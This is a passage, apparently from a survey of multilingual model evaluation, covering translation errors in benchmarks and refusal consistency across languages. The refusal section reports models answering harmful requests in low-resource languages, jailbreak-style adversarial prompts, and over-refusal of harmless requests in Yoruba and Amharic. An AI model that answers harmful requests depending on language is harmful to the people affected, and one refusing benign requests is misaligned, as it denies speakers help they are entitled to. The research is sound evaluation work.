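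It is hard to say how much this matters. The new script treats every reply alike, so the problem does not affect the ten French points it recovered. The German errors above are also plain to anyone who reads both languages. But GPT-5's gain of 8.8 points in Japanese came entirely from rewritten questions, and some of the rewriting did not correct clear mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified most of the changes as making a question clearer or more precise, and corrections of wrong values were the second most common type. In a fairer test, bilingual reviewers would check a random sample of questions without knowing which ones the models had got right.

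### Estimating the cost of a translation error

MGSM used human translators, but many other tests use machine translation. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, estimated how much machine translation errors affect scores. They used English tests that the translation service DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. Professional linguists marked the errors in 225 items, 25 in each of nine languages. For example, "wrong" became *faux* ("false") in the French version of an ethics question, and a Danish science question about stopping distance became one about stopping time.

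So few items can't support an estimate of the effect on accuracy, so for that step language models marked the errors. The data covered 651 translated items from three tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (the English source of MGSM). Eight other models had answered the items in English and in translation. For each answer to a translated item, let $T = 1$ if the translation contains a marked error, $S = 1$ if the English original contains a fault, and $E = 1$ if the same model answered the English version correctly. The main regression is

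$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(\beta_T T + \beta_S S + \beta_E E + C\big),$$

where $C$ adjusts for the language, the test and the model, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. Including $E$ and $S$ matters because a question may be hard, or badly written, before anyone translates it.

An error in the translation lowered the chance of a correct answer by 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on which of four models marked the errors. Among questions that a model had solved in English, the drop was 6.1 to 10.7 points. Errors in the English lowered accuracy by less than four points, and that estimate is generally compatible with no effect. By GPT-5.2's marking, 63% of the translated answers involved an error, and an error lowered accuracy by 6.8 points on average, so the overall loss is about $0.63 \times 6.8 \approx 4.3$ points.

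The weak link is the marking. GPT-5.2 agreed best with the linguists, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.55. It found 44% of the errors they had marked. The next best program reached 0.28, and Llama 4 just 0.13. There are several reasons for this:

- Two annotators may notice the same error but mark different stretches of text. The scoring counted a match only if the overlap covered at least 80% of the shorter stretch.
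- Annotators disagree about what counts as an error. One English science question has "terrestrial plants" where it should have "terrestrial planets", and the German version faithfully repeats the mistake.
- Some differences in meaning are subtle, and GPT-5.2 missed several of them.

There was also only one linguist per language, so nobody knows how well two professionals would have agreed.

The regression uses only whether an item contains an error, not where the error is, so a low F1 matters less than it might seem. Random misses would leave some faulty items counted as clean, which would make the estimated effect of errors too small. But long and complicated questions probably contain more errors and are also harder to answer in a second language, even when translated perfectly. That would make the estimate too large, and controlling for the English answer removes only part of this bias.

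Thellmann and colleagues also used the regression to predict each model's score without translation errors. The predicted scores were 1 to 4.6 points higher, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Translation errors therefore matter little when choosing between models, but they distort the gap between a model's scores in English and in another language, which is what someone studying cross-lingual consistency needs to measure.

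### Earlier warnings

Researchers had been finding such errors for years. XNLI, a test from 2018, requires a model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Professional translators translated the English sentences into 14 languages, and each translated pair kept the label of the English original. To check that the labels still held, the test's creators had people relabel some of the English and French pairs. The new labels matched the originals 85% of the time in English and 83% in French, so the creators concluded that translation had lost nothing.

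Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024), in *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, had native speakers label 200 sentence pairs each in English, Hindi and Urdu. Their labels matched the original ones 90.5% of the time in English, 66.5% in Hindi and 60% in Urdu. In one Urdu pair, the translator had turned "a pretty scary day" into a beautiful day, so it no longer contradicted "a relaxing day". With Google's machine translations instead of the professional ones, the match rose to 80% in Hindi and 71% in Urdu.

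Much of the reported gap between languages was therefore not real. Agrawal and colleagues found an average gap to English of 7 points with the human translations and 2.7 with machine translation. The second figure understates the gap, however, because the model was reading English text that had been translated into the other language and back. The same model's scores when it read the machine translations directly imply a gap of about 4.5 points.

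Spanish MMLU is closer to the factual tests. According to Thellmann and colleagues, Irene Plaza and others reported in 2024 that mistranslations reduced GPT-4's accuracy by 6% to 13% on the Spanish data they examined, and that up to 60% of the model's failures were directly linked to translation errors.

Test builders can introduce errors by translating a question separately from its answer options, which may then no longer fit the sentence they are meant to complete. Yukhymenko and colleagues kept them together when they retranslated four tests into eastern and southern European languages. Average scores rose by 2.4 points on ARC, 1.6 on HellaSwag (a test of choosing the likeliest ending to a passage) and 0.9 on MMLU. Scores also rose on Winogrande, the fourth test, though that gain partly reflects the removal of gender endings that leaked answers.

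### When translated text is too easy

Bad translation can make models look worse in other languages, but translation can also make them look better. Translated text tends to keep the word order and phrasing of its source, a quality linguists call translationese. A model trained mostly on English may therefore do better on Hindi translated from English than on text originally written in Hindi. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* reports, citing earlier work, that translated test sets tend to be easier than native ones.

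Language models also seem to assign higher probabilities to such text. In *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026), models mostly gave machine translations a higher probability than human translations of the same sentences, even where the machine's wording was obviously unnatural.

A model's preference for machine-translated text can also affect scoring. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o judge pairs of answers in 30 languages, one written by a person and the other a version of it that had been through machine translation. They showed each pair in both orders and kept only the consistent verdicts. GPT-4o's bias towards the machine-translated version was slight in high-resource languages and much stronger in low-resource ones.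 A judge with this bias could reward an answer for sounding like translated English, regardless of its content.

The evidence on test scores is mixed. Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*, compared human and machine translations of four language-understanding tests and found negligible differences in three models' scores. They also report that existing tests overestimate performance by up to 7%, because the low-resource languages in those tests are easier for models than low-resource languages in general. Thellmann and colleagues cite this work as evidence that machine-translated tests may overstate what models can do, but the overestimate it reports comes from the choice of languages, not from machine translation.

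On factual questions, errors in machine translation seem to lower scores more than its easier wording raises them. For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) had native speakers of 31 languages write questions about topics of local interest, then had them translated by both people and machines. All 11 models had lower average scores on machine translations of the English questions than on human ones, with relative drops of 2% to 34%. But in Russian, Swedish and Urdu, the models did better on the machine translations.

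The two biases can offset each other. If mistranslation lowers a model's Hindi score by five points and unnaturally easy wording raises it by four, the measured gap will be only one point larger than the one a Hindi speaker would encounter. Correcting the mistranslations alone would make the model look better in Hindi than it is. This applies to the corrected MGSM too, because Gemini wrote the new translations. GPT-5 can evidently solve school problems in Gemini's Telugu, but that may differ slightly from the Telugu that pupils and teachers write.

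### What back-translation can check

A test builder who can't read Telugu can have the questions translated back into English and compare them with the originals. This would have caught the missing "not" in the Girl Scouts question, and also "Thursday", which the search for questions that models failed had missed. The two checks find different errors, so it makes sense to use both.

Skorobogat and colleagues note that back-translation can hide problems such as awkward phrasing, the wrong level of formality and missing cultural nuance. To test how serious this is, they sent 60 sentences full of idioms, ambiguous words and changes of tone through eight sequences of languages each. They found that stronger models often carried an awkward phrase through to the end because they had been told to translate faithfully. The models also ranked in nearly the same order as on ordinary texts, and the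 researchers conclude that the old objections to round-trip translation largely no longer hold.

That conclusion suits their purpose of comparing models as translators. But someone checking a test needs to know whether a particular Telugu question was translated correctly, and a ranking of models doesn't show that. Back-translation can also make a correct translation look wrong, because the error may have been made when translating it back.

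False alarms are most likely in low-resource languages. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reports that back-translations of its scenarios from Zulu shared noticeably fewer words with the English originals than those from other languages, although the meaning stayed fairly close. It also compared the scores of two judges, one reading the models' replies in English translation and the other reading them in the original language. The scores were similar in better-resourced languages but differed slightly in Zulu, perhaps because the translation into English had lost something. Neither comparison shows which direction of translation was at fault.

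### What a small gap means

Even a test with perfect translations may say little about how well a model handles a language. Skorobogat and colleagues compared three open models, each with and without extended reasoning, on two multilingual tests. MT-AIME24 consists of translated competition mathematics, and INCLUDE of exam questions written in each language. They correlated the results with scores on an English test of the same skill and with ratings from LMArena, a site where users compare models' replies:

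| Test | Correlation with the English test | Correlation with user ratings |
|---|---|---|
| MT-AIME24 | 0.94 | −0.09 |
| INCLUDE | 0.83 | −0.26 |
| Round-trip translation | not applicable | 0.94 |

The two question tests seem to measure mathematics and factual knowledge, while round-trip translation measures something closer to what users value. Errors on the question tests support this. Skorobogat and colleagues sorted one model's mistakes by hand and found that every mathematical error in French, Russian and Thai came from faulty reasoning rather than from misreading the question. Models also did most of their reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question.

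These correlations rest on six data points, and the user ratings cover only seven languages, all with plenty of text. The correlations also describe differences between models, whereas consistency is about differences between languages within one model. Still, they help to explain why the gap on MGSM could close so completely. To solve a school problem in French, a model has to understand a few sentences, work out the sum (mostly in English) and write down a number. That is enough to give the same answer in every language, but the result doesn't carry over to answers that a model has to explain in good French.

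### From mathematics to facts

Scoring errors also affect factual questions. Hupkes and Bogoychev counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one after some tidying. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept answering English questions in a form that their program couldn't read, so it scored only 4.8 on the English set and appeared to do 24 points better when asked about a place in the local language than in English. They recognised the problem and left the model out of their analysis of transfer between languages, but a smaller error of the same kind would be much harder to notice.

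Translation errors also affect factual questions, as the drop with machine translation in *MultiLoKo* shows. Correcting such errors removed almost all of the difference between languages on mathematics problems, but that finding doesn't extend to factual questions. A mathematics problem contains everything a model needs to solve it. To answer when an organisation was founded, the model has to recall the year, which it may have seen only in another language, and even a perfect translation of the question doesn't help it do that.

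Two results from the factual tests suggest that recall is the larger problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered nearly all of Goldman and colleagues' translated questions once it had the source article, though the article may also have helped it guess what badly worded questions meant. When Diskind and colleagues let a model choose its reasoning language, most of the 27-point gap between Japanese and English disappeared. The questions hadn't changed, so mistranslation can't have caused most of that gap.

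*MultiLoKo* found that, of the questions the best models answered correctly in the local language or in English, they answered only 46% correctly in both. Human translators translated the questions into English, so machine translation errors didn't lower this figure, but strict scoring and occasional human errors will have.

Scores on translated tests are also a poor guide to local knowledge. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, tested whether a model's score on translated MMLU helps predict its score on tests originally written in the target language, after accounting for the model's size and reading ability in that language. Across 29 models, the translated score helped considerably in predicting results on Swedish entrance and licensing exams, but added nothing significant for questions about Swedish people and events. Those were also the only questions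 without answer options, so the format may be partly responsible.

A large gap is therefore generally better evidence of a real difference than a small one. Translation errors lowered scores by about four points on average in the European languages that Thellmann and colleagues studied. Errors of that size could explain most of the four to six points by which open models did worse on quiz questions in Spanish or Dutch than in English. Translation errors can't explain a 27-point gap in Japanese unless the translations are far worse than anyone has reported. In languages such as Urdu, where even professional translators lost the meaning of so many XNLI pairs, problems with the test could still explain much of a large gap.

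## Do models refuse the same harmful requests in every language?

Refusals of harmful requests look easier to compare across languages than factual answers, because a reply either refuses or doesn't. Let $r(x)$ be 1 if the model refuses request $x$ and 0 otherwise. The requirement then becomes

$$x \sim y \;\Rightarrow\; r(x) = r(y).$$

Two replies agree if they have the same value, so nobody has to decide whether "coffee" means the same as "coffee, or sometimes lemon peel".

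Someone still has to label each reply, but judges tend to agree on whether a reply is a refusal. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) had two model judges from different companies label the same replies from two chatbots. In a pilot, the judges' agreement on refusal, measured by kappa, was above 0.95 for both chatbots. Their agreement on whether a reply gave useful help with something harmful was only 0.47 for one chatbot and 0.21 for the other. The gap between the two labels was much smaller in the main experiment (0.95 for refusal and 0.88 for harmful help), perhaps because harmful replies were less rare there.

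### What a refusal rate hides

A model that refuses every request in every language is perfectly consistent, and so is one that never refuses. A useful test therefore needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones. If a model explains in English how to kill a frozen computer program but declines in Hindi because of the word "kill", it is also being inconsistent, and the Hindi speaker is worse off.

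A reply can count as a failure to refuse even if it is nonsense that helps nobody do harm. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how an international network of government AI safety institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. Asked in Telugu about a man's family, one model switched between Telugu and English and ended up describing where an unrelated actress was born. Nonsense like this was more common in Telugu, Farsi and Swahili.

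Some replies begin with a warning and then give the help anyway. In one case, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model listed the practical conditions for such a test and recommended talking to a lawyer. The model judge accepted the reply because of the warning, while the human reviewer rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test. Replies like this were the most common reason the judge and the reviewers disagreed. They disagreed on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin.

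Refusals can also be indirect. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a flat "no", which Vij and colleagues attribute to politeness. In Cantonese, they sometimes offered a lawful alternative without refusing the request, or told the user not to do what they had asked about. Counting only explicit refusals would make the models look less safe in these languages than they are.

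The institutes therefore focused on how many replies were acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. Human reviewers made the final judgments. On average, 85.1% of one model's replies were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, and every language came within roughly 10–15% of English. On privacy, the share of acceptable replies in English was about 8 points below that of the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other. Both models were weakest on adversarial prompts, especially outside English.

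A model can give unacceptable replies at similar rates in two languages and still answer the same request differently in each. The reviewers found no significant difference between Cantonese and English in how often replies were unacceptable. But some requests got an acceptable reply in English and an unacceptable one in Cantonese, and about as many got the reverse, so the conflicts cancelled out in the totals. Most of these conflicts came from real differences in what the models wrote. However, the institutes generally relied on a single run per language, and a model may also write different things when asked twice in English.

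### Refusals in 23 languages

Researchers reported in 2023 that safety training carried over poorly to low-resource languages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (June 2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured the problem again with three small open models. They took 572 harmful and 500 harmless English requests and translated them into the other languages with Google Translate. They grouped the 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. High-resource languages make up more than 1% of it, and low-resource languages less than 0.1%.

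On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The 44-point gap between the high- and low-resource groups means that at least 44 of every 100 requests were refused in the first group but not in the second, by the same rule as for accuracies in the section on factual answers. The models always picked the most probable token, so random variation between runs can't explain the gap.

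The averages cover very different cases. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, followed by the percentage of harmless ones.

| Language | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5 / 0.4 | 97.9 / 2.0 | 92.7 / 0.4 |
| Japanese | 80.8 / 0.8 | 89.7 / 2.4 | 57.0 / 0.6 |
| Hindi | 66.3 / 3.4 | 92.7 / 1.4 | 67.0 / 1.2 |
| Swahili | 22.9 / 9.0 | 86.2 / 1.0 | 38.6 / 0.8 |
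| Amharic | 4.4 / 5.4 | 72.7 / 14.4 | 9.8 / 7.0 |
| Yoruba | 43.5 / 39.8 | 66.6 / 30.4 | 20.8 / 9.8 |

The amount of text available in a language doesn't fully determine how often a model refuses harmful requests in it. Japanese has plenty of text, yet Llama refused just over half of the harmful requests in Japanese. Gemma refused a larger share in Swahili than Llama did in any high-resource language except English, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch and Russian.

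The refusal rate for harmless requests, the second number in each cell, matters as much as the rate for harmful ones. Qwen refused harmful requests more often in Yoruba than in Swahili, but it also refused 40% of the harmless Yoruba requests, so it hardly distinguished between the two kinds. In Amharic it refused harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones. Across the three models, refusal of harmless requests rose from about 1% in high-resource languages to about 10% in low-resource ones, or 6.5% without Yoruba. Speakers of low-resource languages therefore get less protection and, to a lesser extent, less help.

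GPT-4o-mini labelled the replies. In a check of 600 replies in low-resource languages, its labels matched human labels 92.5% of the time, but it counted 146 refusals and people counted 127. The true refusal rates in these languages are therefore probably a little lower than reported.

### Where the failure lies

A model might answer a harmful request in Swahili because its internal state doesn't mark the request as harmful, or because it does mark the harm but this doesn't lead to a refusal. Both failures look the same in the model's output, so Aziz and colleagues examined internal states to tell them apart.

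While a model reads a request, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers. Call the list at one middle layer, after the last token of the request, $h(x)$. Aziz and colleagues averaged these lists over harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages, giving $\mu_H$, and over harmless ones, giving $\mu_N$. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, is a direction from harmless to harmful. A request's harmfulness score is how far it lies along that direction:

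$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = h(x) \cdot v.$$

They then scored requests in the other 13 languages, which they had not used to find the direction. They measured how often a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which would be 0.5 by chance. The result was above 0.85 for most languages and far above chance for all of them, including some in which the models refused few harmful requests.

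Harmful requests in low-resource languages did, however, score lower than those in high-resource languages. As an invented example, suppose a model refuses whenever the score is above 6, and that in English harmful requests average 10 and harmless ones 2. If the averages in Swahili are 4 and −4, the two groups are just as far apart as in English, but few harmful requests score above 6. The model therefore answers most of them, even though its internal state differs between them and harmless requests.

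If this is right, raising the scores should restore refusals, and it often did. Low-resource languages needed a larger increase than high-resource ones. Aziz and colleagues then built a fix that needs no retraining. For each language, a simple classifier uses 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, along with the high-resource data, to identify which requests to treat as harmful. The software raises the score of those requests while the model writes its reply. Refusal of harmful requests in low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. The models could hardly have learned what harm is from so few examples, which suggests that they already contained much of the necessary information.

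After the repair, the models still failed to refuse a third of harmful requests, for reasons that differed by model. In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were requests that the classifier had wrongly marked as harmless. In Qwen, 68% were requests that the classifier had correctly marked as harmful but the model answered even with the raised score. A shifted threshold therefore can't be the whole explanation.

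The test of separation also has a weakness, because its harmful and harmless requests differ in topic as well as in harm. The harmful ones came from collections designed to test safety, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. A model that detected only the topic of a Khmer request could still separate them quite well. Pairs of requests such as killing a program and killing a person would make a harder test. The score's effect on refusals shows that the direction is more than a marker of topic in the high-resource languages, but we can't infer from this how much of the separation in Khmer comes from topic alone.

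A low score can be described as a failure to represent the harm or a failure to act on it, and the choice is also partly a matter of wording, because a weak signal is a bit of both. The practical difference is clearer, because a missing signal would require much more training in the language, whereas a weak one may need only a new threshold. For these three models, the results suggest a weak signal in many of the low-resource languages, though not for every request.

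### Does the translated request still ask for the same thing?

A mistranslation can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. The model should answer that request, so a test that counts the answer as a failure is wrong. Aziz and colleagues checked for this by translating the requests back into English and using a program to score how similar they were to the originals. The harmful requests scored 90.3 out of 100 in Thai and 92.4 in Swahili, but the models refused an average of 82% of them in Thai and 49% in Swahili. Loss of meaning, at least of the kind this score can detect, doesn't explain the difference. However, a request can keep its meaning and still be very unnatural, which the score doesn't measure.

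In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) used GPT-5-mini to translate several English safety tests into 11 languages. They then had Gemma 3 12B label 1,213 requests as harmful or benign in each language, without seeing the other versions. Of the requests it labelled harmful in English, it labelled 6.7% benign in translation.

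Much of that is the judge's own error. Even for the English requests, which weren't translated, its labels matched the tests' official ones only 88.7% of the time. For the translations, they matched between 85.2% and 88.4% of the time. The drop of at most 3.5 points roughly indicates how often translation changed the label. It is small compared with a gap of 44 points, but these 11 languages include none of the six in Aziz and colleagues' low-resource group, for which machine translation is likely to be worse.

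A model asked to translate harmful requests may refuse. In two of the test sets that Al Sahili and colleagues used, 978 of 6,820 translations failed at first. Failures in their trials had included refusals, missing messages and badly formatted output. Repeated attempts with another model and stricter instructions left only four failures. If translation models refuse the worst requests most often, dropping all 978 would have made the translated test milder than the English one.

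Checking the translations can skew a test in the same way. Zhou and colleagues used a model to check whether each translated request kept its intent, and discarded those for which it answered no or gave no answer. This removed 14 of the 17 requests about chemical and biological harm that reached this stage, often because the model gave no answer. It also removed all 28 copyright requests. The model marked 24 of these as having lost their intent even in the unchanged English version.

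### When refusals rise outside English

In October 2026, Al Sahili and colleagues published results that don't fit a simple decline from English to other languages. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two of the models in Aziz and colleagues' study, on the same requests in English and the 11 other languages.

Llama refused direct harmful requests less often in most other languages than in English, roughly as expected. It refused 97.5% of the unsafe requests in one English set, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish, with significant drops in nine of the 11 languages. Qwen's refusals of the same requests hardly changed in most languages, but it refused more safe requests that merely sound dangerous. It refused 6.4% of these in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% elsewhere, a significant increase in every language. A single safety score would not show that Llama had become too lenient and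 Qwen too strict.

The size of the gap also depended on the test. The two studies overlap in Hindi, where we can compare the same models on different sets of direct harmful requests:

| Model | Set used by Aziz and colleagues | JailbreakBench | XSTest, unsafe part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −25.7 | −10.0 | −11.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −23.2 | −9.0 | +2.4 |

Each figure is the Hindi refusal rate minus the English rate, in percentage points. The requests, translators and judges all differed, so we can't tell which mattered most. But it makes little sense to speak of a single refusal gap between Hindi and English, even for one model.

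The most surprising result was that Llama and Qwen refused elaborate adversarial prompts, which people write to get past safety training, more often in Bengali than in English. Of 90 such prompts, Llama refused 28.9% in English and 56.7% in Bengali, while Qwen refused 18.9% in English, 60.0% in Bengali and 58.9% in Hindi. Llama also refused slightly more in Hindi than in English, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

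This doesn't mean the models are safer in Bengali. Even when they didn't refuse, their replies outside English were less harmful, scoring 51 out of 100 for Llama and 55 for Qwen, compared with 73 for each in English. Al Sahili and colleagues think the models are worse at following long, intricate instructions in other languages. A prompt that relies on a complicated scenario fails if the model can't follow it. If so, the protection comes from the models' poor command of the language, and it may disappear as they improve.

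### Replies that stop too early

Part of the drop in harmfulness may be an artefact of the 768-token limit Al Sahili and colleagues set on each reply. Many scripts need more tokens than English for the same content, so a reply in Bengali is more likely to be cut off before it reaches anything specific. It then gets a lower harmfulness score, although the model might have gone on to give the same help as in English.

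When harmfulness scores rose outside English, as Llama's did on direct requests in Turkish, truncation probably made the increase look smaller than it was. When scores fell, as they did for the adversarial prompts, truncation may account for some of the fall. It can't account for much of the rise in refusals, because a model usually refuses in its first sentences.

Aziz and colleagues used a much lower limit of 128 tokens, so some replies may have stopped after a warning, before they reached harmful advice. These could be wrongly counted as refusals, especially in scripts that need many tokens. Raising the limit is an easy fix. Zhou and colleagues found that a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 10% of one model's replies, and more in some language versions than in others. They raised the limit to 4,096, which left 0.8% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies incomplete and none of DeepSeek's.

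### Translating part of a request

Most tests translate the whole request, so they don't show which part of it affects whether the model refuses. Zhou and colleagues split each request into the words that ask for an action and the words that name the harmful subject. They put each part into English, Chinese or Spanish, making nine versions of each request, and left the connecting words in English. After the checks described above, 190 of the original 300 requests remained.

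The main comparison was between two versions of a request, one with only the first part translated and the other with only the second part translated into the same language. The second part is usually longer, so the versions also differed in how much text was translated. Their refusal rates differed by about 5.3 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash in both languages and for DeepSeek in Spanish. For DeepSeek in Chinese, they differed by half a point in the opposite direction.

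None of these four results passed the planned statistical test. On their own, the three larger ones had p-values between 0.013 and 0.021, below the usual limit of 0.05. But the study had six planned tests, and running more tests makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. The Holm correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by six, the next smallest by five and so on, then raising any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. The correction raised all three p-values to 0.065.

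DeepSeek's Spanish result differed from its Chinese one by 5.8 points, a difference that remained significant after the correction. Zhou and colleagues added two more models after seeing the first results. In one of them, Mistral Small 4, the choice of part changed the refusal rate in Spanish by 13.7 points, which remained significant after correction for 12 tests. Because the addition was exploratory, this result needs repeating. The other, GPT-5.4-mini, refused at least 97.4% of the harmful requests in all nine versions.

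The three results that missed the limit don't show that the choice of part has no effect. For Gemini in Spanish, the data are consistent with an effect of anywhere from 1.6 to 9.1 points. However, the study is weak evidence about the large gaps in Aziz and colleagues' results, because Chinese and Spanish are both high-resource languages.

### Larger and newer models

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested models in 12 European languages. They counted harmful replies to harmful requests rather than refusals, and a useless reply is neither. The standard Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to 2.0% of requests in six widely used languages, such as German and Spanish, and to 18.5% in six others, such as Polish and Latvian. The 70B version gave harmful replies to 1.6% and 4.4%. Size evidently helps, but both models did worse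 in the second group.

Models had written the requests separately in each language from the same list of crimes and styles, so the requests weren't translations of each other. The results show unequal safety, but they can't show that a model refused a request in German and fulfilled the same one in Latvian. The languages labeled "low-resource" include Polish, which Aziz and colleagues count as high-resource, but none as scarce online as Amharic.

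Overall results for the strongest models can hide large gaps between languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that Mythos rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. These findings don't rule out such a gap. If one test request in 20 were in a language where a model refused 49% of the time instead of 98%, its overall refusal rate would fall by only about two and a half percentage points.

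### Safety training in several languages

The obvious remedy is to include more languages in safety training. To test this, Krasnodębska and colleagues started with versions of Llama 3.1 that other people had altered so that they seldom refused. They retrained these models on pairs of replies to harmful requests, one a refusal and one harmful, using direct preference optimisation, which makes the refusal more probable relative to the harmful reply. They varied only the languages of the examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies after retraining, with "major" for the six widely used languages and "minor" for the other six.

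| Training languages | Examples | 70B, major | 70B, minor | 8B, major | 8B, minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0 | 67.2 | 68.7 | 59.8 | 59.0 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.2 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Six major languages | 17,334 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 6.0 |

The 70B model's results support training in all 12 languages. After English-only training, the model still gave harmful replies to 19.8% of Slovenian requests, compared with 1.5% after training in all 12. But the second run also used 12 times as many examples, which may explain part of the improvement. A fairer comparison would have kept the total at 2,889 examples, as in the English-only run, and spread them over the 12 languages.

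The 8B model behaved differently. Its safety training transferred to the minor languages, where it produced fewer harmful replies after English-only training than after training in all 12. But it also often stopped answering in the language of the question, which made it less useful to speakers of German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The share of replies in the right language fell by nearly 40% for those four languages.

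Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model in one language at a time, which should keep the number of examples about equal. After English training, 0.9% of replies in English and 6.2% in Latvian were harmful. After Latvian training, 8.1% of replies in Latvian and 35.0% in English were harmful. Refusals transferred much better from English to Latvian than the other way round, perhaps because the model had already learned far more from English text. Training also tended to have similar effects on related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Spanish and Portuguese.

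OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the safest standard model tested, giving harmful replies to no more than 2% of requests. It almost always refuses with the same English sentence, whatever language the user writes in. This counts as nearly perfect consistency under the formula at the start of this section, even though a Latvian speaker who knows no English can't read the refusal.

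## When is a different answer the correct one?

The correct answer to some questions depends on who is asking, although the comparisons so far have mostly assumed that it doesn't. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* gives the example "Should I leave a tip after dining at a restaurant?" The usual answer is yes for someone in the United States and no for someone in Japan. A model that answers yes in English and no in Japanese may be serving both people well, yet it violates the requirement of one answer in every language.

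Unlike "uncle" and *jiujiu*, the English and Japanese questions about tipping mean the same thing. But neither mentions a place, so the listener has to assume one. Someone who hears the question in Japanese will probably think of a restaurant in Japan.

### Putting the place back

Write $g(q, p)$ for the correct answer to question $q$ in place $p$. Then $g(\text{tip}, \text{United States})$ is yes and $g(\text{tip}, \text{Japan})$ is no. If $M(x, p)$ is the model's answer to $x$ when the user also states the place, the requirement becomes

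$$x \sim y \;\Rightarrow\; M(x, p) \equiv M(y, p) \quad \text{for every place } p.$$

A model that always answers correctly meets this requirement, as long as $q$ has one correct answer in each place. If $x$ and $y$ both express $q$, its answer to both is $g(q, p)$. For example, the answer to "Should I tip in a restaurant in Japan?" is no in every language. The conflict arises only when $p$ is missing, because the original requirement then compares the correct answers for two different countries.

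Here $p$ is the place whose rules or customs matter, which may not be where the asker is. For example, a Japanese speaker in Osaka who is planning a trip to New York needs the answer "yes".

Liu and colleagues' round-trip definition doesn't account for place, so it counts a model that answers yes in English and no in Japanese as maximally inconsistent, even when the correct answer depends on the country. Naming the country in the question solves this problem without changing the definition.

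### Which answers vary?

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues at Google, 2026) introduces LocQA, a test built from 44 questions that name no place. Several of the examples below come from it.

| Kind of question | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Law and public services | What is the emergency phone number? | 911 in Mexico, 112 in Spain |
| Custom | What colour is a traditional wedding dress? | White in the United States, red in China |
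| School systems | When do middle schoolers go back to school? | September in France, April in Japan |
| Units | How high is this temperature? | 104 °F for an American, 40 °C for a French person |
| Nearest word names a different thing | What colour is a pumpkin? | Orange for an American pumpkin, green for a Japanese *kabocha* |
| The language itself | What is the first letter of the alphabet? | A in English, alef in Hebrew |
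| Fixed facts | What is the largest ocean on Earth? | The Pacific, everywhere |

Differences in units hardly need an exception to the test of sameness. The two temperatures in the example from *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) are equal, so a competent judge would count them as the same answer, even though the French reader can't easily use the first one.

The pumpkin example is partly a translation problem. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) report in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* that GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, but "green" when asked specifically about pumpkins in Japan. Naming the country helped the model, but it doesn't fully fix the question, because the Japanese word, *kabocha*, refers to a squash that is green in California too.

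When a question is about the alphabet, the language it is asked in is a good guide to the answer. Someone who asks in Hebrew for the first letter of the alphabet probably wants the answer "alef", even if they are in Paris.

Translators can also accidentally tie a question to one country. Mor-Lan and colleagues told their translators to use the general Hebrew word for "parliament" instead of "Knesset", which means the Israeli parliament. If the translators used "Knesset", a question about the number of seats would have one correct answer in Hebrew, while the answer in English would depend on which parliament was meant.

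### Language is weak evidence of place

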